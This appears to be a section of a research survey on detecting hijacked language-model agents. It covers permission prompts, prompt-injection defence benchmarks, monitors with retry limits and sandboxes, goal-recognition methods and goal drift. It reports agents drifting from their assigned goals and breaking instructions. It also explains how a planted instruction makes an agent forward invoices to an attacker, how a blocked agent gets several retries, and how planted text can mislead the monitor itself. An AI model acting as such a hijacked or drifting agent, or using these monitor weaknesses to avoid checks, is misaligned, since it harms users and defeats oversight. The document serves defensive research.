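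Many users turn permission prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of damage that agents do to files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py doesn't show what the script will do.

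People who turn off approval prompts can still oversee an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve actions and interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users. They seem to watch the work as it happens instead of judging each command.

### Why some false alarms are hard to remove

A better model would make fewer mistakes, but some legitimate actions look like hijacks because users leave decisions to documents, and most instructions in documents are harmless. On GitHub, attacks made up 2% of the hidden text aimed at AI. Two thirds of that text was notes written for a project's own agents, and the screening models wrongly flagged 101 of these notes as attacks.

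Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that a defence can succeed on AgentDojo by ignoring every outside instruction or holding the agent to its first plan, because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They built the AgentDyn benchmark so that all 60 tasks require a change of plan and include at least one helpful instruction from a third party. A checkout page might include an instruction to log in first, which might require a code from the user's inbox. A monitor given only the user's request to buy something could reasonably flag the agent for opening the inbox.

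*AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark paper, sorts the same 60 tasks by what the user left unspecified. Only 18 requests are fully specified, while 30 leave details such as a recipient open and 12 leave open what the agent should do.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences on AgentDyn. The results for several of them with GPT-4o as the agent were:

| Defence | How it works | Attack-free tasks completed | Attack success |
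|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters suspicious tool results | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious tool results | 10% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | Picks the tools before the agent starts | 8% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates the permitted tools during the task | 7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Writes a plan and checks departures from it | 30% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |

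Every defence in the table that kept attack success below 5% also stopped the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. These defences work in different ways, so a flaw in one design probably doesn't explain the failures.

False alarms may do less damage in deployment than in this test, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. They did this because agents that stopped to ask scored badly. A deployed agent could ask whether it may open the inbox, and a false alarm would then interrupt the user briefly instead of making the whole task fail.

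### Making false alarms cheaper

A second check can remove many of the false alarms that a quick first check raises, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first check flagged. If the error rates of auto mode's two stages held for hijacks and one action in 10,000 were hijacked, the second stage would remove about 81,000 false alarms per million actions and let through about 10 hijacks. Under the decision rule, the second stage is worth using unless a missed hijack does more harm than about 7,800 false alarms.

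A monitor can also send its objection to the agent instead of the user, as auto mode does. According to Anthropic, a false alarm then usually leads to only one retry. OpenAI's Codex does something similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little harm. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. A reviewing model checked them instead and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

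Letting an agent retry after a block also lets a hijacked agent retry. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row gives the hijacked agent up to three attempts. If auto mode missed each attempt independently 17% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. The real figure should be lower because attempts at the same theft are likely to be similar, but a limit on retries is still necessary.

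Checking only actions that could do lasting harm also saves effort. Auto mode concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who see too many reviews to extend the sandbox to cover their ordinary safe work, and not to train the reviewer to approve everything.

An operator can also make more actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then judges the command from a short report of its effects, such as which files it deleted. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

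This helps when a command's text reveals little about what it will do. A command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. Wu and colleagues tested 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that used the same request and command. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Each of the six existing systems they compared it with, including auto mode, let harm through in at least 35% of the dangerous tasks.

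Caper can't undo anything that leaves the computer, so it cuts off the network while it tests a command. Forwarding the invoices would therefore still need a decision before the messages go out, unless the email program delayed them.

The remaining questions for the user could also cover larger decisions. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as one way to reduce fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must concern the plan's quality, not its safety, but they suggest that people read plans before they answer.

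## How far the methods carry over to open-ended language model agents

Researchers developed goal recognition in small worlds where they could list every goal, write down the effects of every action and rely on the agent to pursue one goal fairly efficiently. None of these conditions fully holds for an email or coding agent. Later work has relaxed each condition to some extent, but almost none of it involves an attacker.

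### From a list of goals to any sentence

A long list of goals is manageable. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) handled lists of more than a thousand goals by using a hierarchy of tasks. An abstract task such as "deal with the invoices" breaks down into smaller and smaller tasks, ending in actions such as opening a message. The program adds an artificial task at the top, which can turn into any goal on the list, and requires the plan to begin with the observed actions. The planner runs once, and the goal in the resulting plan is the answer, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's method would need two runs for every goal.

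In a disaster-response domain with nearly 2,000 goals, the planner solved 84% of the problems within ten minutes, with a median time of 43 seconds. In a cooking domain with more than 1,000 combinations of dishes, it solved 99%, with a median of 3.7 seconds.

The program usually recognised the kind of disaster task after a few actions but often got the details wrong. For example, one goal was to provide heating for a particular person, but the plan mentioned only the place, so the actions didn't show which person there the heating was for. In the cooking domain, a cook who has made a starter and a main course may have finished or be about to make dessert. Someone watching the invoice agent has the same difficulty, because the attacker's goal includes everything in the user's goal and adds to it.

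The 2,000 goals came from only ten templates with different people and places filled in, whereas an attacker can ask for anything they can put into words. Templates might still cover many attacks, since "send these files to this address" describes many thefts. But they probably wouldn't include "leave the contract deadline out of the summary", which was one of the attacks in the public competition.

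### Asking a language model to propose the goals

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had a language model write the list of goals and estimate the probabilities that inverse planning needs. Their method works as follows:

1. The model proposes candidate goals, about 20 in the experiments, and can also give each a prior probability.
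2. Before each step, the model receives what the agent can see. For each candidate goal, a separate call asks how likely each possible action would be if the agent had that goal.
3. After the agent acts, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule, and the result becomes the prior for the next step.

In the first experiment, an agent walks through rooms looking for lunch. It passes up a Mexican restaurant, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and goes back to eat at a Chinese one. The best explanation is that it prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. With GPT-4o, the method gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly, and 11.9% when told to think step by step. Two other prompting methods became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, because that was what it finally ate.

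When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still walked away, the method gave the same explanation a probability of only 0.3%. The movements were identical, so the observer could tell the two cases apart only by knowing what the agent had seen. A monitor that never reads tool results, such as Anthropic's, could not make this distinction.

Gelpí and colleagues then tested ten paths with seven language models. With GPT-4o, the method's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, while the answers to direct questions showed no significant correlation. The smaller models tended to improve most when code did the arithmetic. Using code this way could also help with the overconfident scores that Gusmão and colleagues found when models ranked goals directly.

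On a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment, the method with GPT-4 identified the goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. It did much worse than people when the person searching had a false belief about where the object was (46.6% against 76.7%). Current models might do considerably better.

In another test, which didn't restrict the actions, a simulated office worker called Alice chose four meals. Three of the choices reflected illness or a lack of options. The model wrote 20 guesses about Alice's tastes and six possible choices for each meal, and a program measured how close Alice's actual choice was in meaning to each of the six. The method gave Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's real preferences, a probability of 37%. Direct questioning gave them 5% and mostly led to the conclusion that Alice liked plain or comfort food.

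Matching by meaning would be risky in a hijack monitor. "Email the summary to the accountant" means almost the same whether the address is the accountant's or the attacker's, so the monitor would probably match both to the same honest action.

### Goals written after the fact

The attacker's goal might not be on the monitor's list before the agent acts on it. The monitor could then add it, but a goal written to explain an action will always explain it well. Suppose 1% of runs involve an attacker, and the monitor adds "send the invoices to this address" only after the agent has tried to do so. If the monitor gives that goal the whole 1%, the posterior is 72%, as in the earlier worked example. If it could equally have written any of 1,000 such goals, and no other goal involves forwarding the invoices, this goal's prior should be 0.001%, and the posterior is about 0.25%.

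The lower figure is too pessimistic, because many attackers want data sent to an outside address. If a third of them do, the posterior probability that *some* attacker is behind the action is about 46%. The monitor can calculate this without identifying the exact goal, but it needs a reasonable estimate of how often attackers want this kind of action.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) addresses the same problem in robotics. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a chore, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size, and a model that reads images and text writes possible goals as short Python programs. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstrator's behaviour would have been under each program. The score is also higher for programs specific enough to make the demonstration more likely than plausible alternatives, and the model uses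 the scores to write better programs. After one demonstration, the robot's success rate on new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than with a simpler use of the same kind of model. After three, it was 28 points higher. The method doesn't need a list of goals, but it still needs a planner and a three-dimensional model of the scene.

### When the monitor makes the agent's mistakes

Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose biased or stereotyped explanations. Errors in the likelihoods could be worse in a hijack monitor. If the planted sentence about company policy misleads the monitor as well as the agent, the monitor might assign forwarding the invoices a probability of 0.3 under the user's goal instead of 0.002. That would lower the posterior for the attacker's goal from 72% to 1.7%. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because the error is in its inputs.

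A monitor built on a different model from the agent's might be less likely to make the same mistake, but attacks that beat the most resistant model in the public competition often worked on other models too. Hiding the planted text from the monitor prevents the text from misleading it, but also deprives it of information, as the restaurant experiment shows.

### Actions without a planning model

The disaster-response model has 30 kinds of action and 46 rules for breaking down tasks, all written by hand. Nobody can do the same for a command line, where one command can run any program, or for the web, where any page can offer new actions. A monitor in these settings has to get its probabilities from a language model, from counts over honest runs, or from re-running the agent.

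Without a planner, the monitor no longer has a cost calculation that anyone can check. Two observers with the same domain model and step costs will compute the same cost for each plan, but two language models may assign different probabilities to the same action, and the posterior depends heavily on that estimate. The restaurant experiments involved choices among a few ordinary moves, so they are weak evidence that language models can estimate the probability of rare actions.

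Reward functions written as code could restore some of the transparency. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a reward function as a program, based on recordings of an expert at work. The system tries many versions of the program and improves the better ones. It learned accurate rewards on several benchmarks, including one in which agents operate Android phones. An operator could read such a program and check whether it rewards sending files to strangers. However, a program learned without recordings of hijacked agents would describe only the honest task.

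### An agent that acts on a mistaken belief

Inverse planning usually attributes an inefficient action to a different goal or to carelessness, but the agent may instead be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by studying both the actions and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B.

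The agent received a text map of a maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 squares, and from no inner walls to a single winding route. On the smallest mazes, 97% of the agent's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest mazes and 67% on those with the most walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. An observer who expected the same efficiency on every maze would therefore mistake the agent's lower efficiency on harder mazes for a sign of another goal.

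Some mazes also contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always succeeded. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A recogniser with "get the key" on its list of possible goals could easily report a second goal that nobody had given the agent.

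To find out how the agent represented the maze, the researchers trained a probe to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. It was right for about 70% of squares, though it often spread the positions of the agent and the goal over neighbouring squares. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Part of that 58% could be chance, since one or two of the four directions usually lead towards any given square.

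The researchers also used a probe to try to read the agent's plan. It got the next move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards, but it got all of the next five moves right in only about 7% of cases. In preliminary tests, altering the agent's activations had little effect on its behaviour unless the researchers altered every layer at once, so the decoded maps may not guide the agent.

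Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show what an agent is trying to do. A weak agent can fail at a goal it has, and an agent with a bad goal can behave well while that serves its goal. Their results support the point about weak agents, but their agent had no hidden goal, so they did not test the second point. The objection is less serious for a monitor that only has to decide whether to allow one action. The monitor should stop the email to a stranger's address even if the agent believes the address belongs to the accountant.

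Reading an agent's internal activity also requires access to the model, and there are no labelled maps of what an email agent should believe about a mailbox. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to practical work by studying coding tasks with several parts. The researchers could read the model's next subgoal from the activity of a few attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text. When they copied that activity into a task in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation.

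One proposal is that the model keeps re-reading its goal from the task description and comparing it with the progress so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from word to word. If hijacked agents work the same way, a planted sentence could compete with the user's request at every step. This would fit the way an agent forwards the invoices and then returns to the summary.

### Recovering a reward from a model's outputs

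Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, also works on language models to a degree. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language and then tried to recover the training reward from their outputs. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy, although many different rewards fitted the same outputs.

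Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore estimated a probability distribution over rewards. They paired each text $o^+$ from the trained model with a text $o^-$ that the original model wrote for the same prompt. The probability of preferring $o^+$ is

$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta \cdot (\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}$$

where $\phi$ turns a text into a list of numbers, $\theta$ gives the reward's weight on each number, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Bayes' rule then shows which weights fit all the pairs.

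The researchers fed in the pairs in five batches, and the distribution narrowed with each. When they trained a new model on the reward recovered from the first batch alone, it avoided toxic words by drifting off topic or breaking off. With the rewards from later batches, it became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. The estimates were more uncertain for texts that differed more from the training data. A hijack monitor could use this uncertainty to flag unfamiliar runs that it can't judge reliably.

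The rest of the method is poorly suited to detecting hijacking. It uses many short texts to recover what a model learned in training, and it needs the original model for comparison. A planted email changes the agent's goal within a single run, without retraining the agent.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) is closer to what monitoring requires. It proves that, under standard assumptions, ordinary training on examples is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and it derives a reward for each token from the trained model's probabilities. An operator could in principle train a model on honest runs and use these rewards to score each new step. A low score would mean the step was unlike honest work, but it wouldn't identify whose goal the step served.

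### Goals that drift without an attacker

An agent can also lose track of its goal when nobody is attacking it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), agents managed a simulated share portfolio. In one test, the agent's real goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the real goal almost perfectly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

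The agents failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones. A monitor that judges each proposed call has nothing to judge when the agent doesn't make one. Geib and Goldman's method of looking for missing actions would be more suitable here.

The length of the record alone accounted for little of the drift. Most agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit phase with one long meaningless message, but drift increased when the record was filled with nonsense replies in the agent's name. The researchers suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

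*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models. During 30 steps of pressure from news items and messages, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal. But when the models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In a system where agents hand work to each other, a monitor could therefore see an agent pursue the wrong goal from its first action, with no planted instruction in the record.

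Drift and attack can also overlap. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when material in their environment appealed to a value such as security or privacy. An attacker could write such material without including any commands.

Sometimes the user changes the request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) finds that agents often handle such changes badly, for example by putting the user's new value in the wrong field of a tool call. In the record, this mistake could look just like an attack that alters one argument. A monitor that checks the agent's actions against the original request would also raise an alarm when the agent correctly follows the new one.

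### Runs of a thousand steps

AgentDrift's labelled runs have 3 to 11 steps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for the research organisation METR) reports that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. *ContextEcho* (2026), which studied 57 real coding sessions, reports that such sessions can run to hundreds or thousands of turns. Even leading models drifted from their usual assistant manner in these sessions, so a monitor that has learned how an agent normally writes could wrongly flag a long session as hijacked.

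Longer runs also call for a lower assumed chance of a switch at each step. With the 0.1% chance used in the earlier example, 63% of honest-looking runs of 1,000 steps would contain a switch. If the true figure is one run in 1,000, the chance per step is about one in a million. Forwarding the invoices after a long stretch of honest work then raises the probability of a hijack to only about 0.25%, compared with 72% under the earlier assumption. A detector could recover some of this lost sensitivity by assuming a higher chance of a switch only after the agent reads outside text.

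If a monitor rereads the whole record before every action, the number of tokens it reads grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 500 tokens, the monitor reads 27,500 tokens over 10 steps and about 250 million over 1,000. Testing 20 candidate goals in separate calls would multiply either figure by 20. The monitor needs much less computation if it stores the processed record between checks, leaves out tool results, or skips actions that can do no harm.

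A monitor could also check once per subgoal. A day's programming includes installing libraries, finding a bug, writing tests and perhaps asking a colleague for access. A recogniser that treats each of these as a separate goal would report a change every few minutes. In a hierarchical model, a subgoal is legitimate if the user's task can be broken down into steps that include it. For a language model agent, another model would have to judge this, and an attacker could mislead it by describing a theft as a necessary step. The monitor would also have to work out which calls belong to the same subgoal, since agents often work on several at once.

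Parallel agents make this harder. If one agent collects the invoices in a file and another uploads the file, neither record contains the whole theft. Höller and colleagues' method can represent the interleaved plans of several agents, but the order of the actions may not help much in separating those plans. In their cooking domain, the actions for one three-course meal could occur in more than $2 \times 10^{37}$ orders.

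### Inferring the goal or limiting the agent

Supporters of goal inference can argue that it is progressing rapidly. Language models can now propose goals that nobody listed in advance, and even small models give useful estimates when code does the arithmetic. These estimates should improve as models do. A monitor that can infer what a task requires can also allow the kind of unusual steps that the tool filter blocked on AgentDyn.

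However, better models don't supply missing facts, such as the limits that requests in the permission-check tests left unstated. Agents also become more capable along with their monitors, and attackers may too.

Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes that the system surrounding an agent, rather than the agent itself, should require fresh authorisation whenever the task changes materially. Soto argues that this is needed because an agent can keep a legitimate goal and still invent workarounds that exceed its authority.

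This is the more dependable approach for actions that nobody can undo. A rule that the agent must ask before it writes to a new address stops the invoice theft whatever the attacker wants, and also stops an agent that is overeager or has the wrong address. But the system has to notice that the task has changed, which is easy with a new address and much harder when a coding agent starts editing different files in the same project. In that case, the system would have to infer what the agent is now trying to do.
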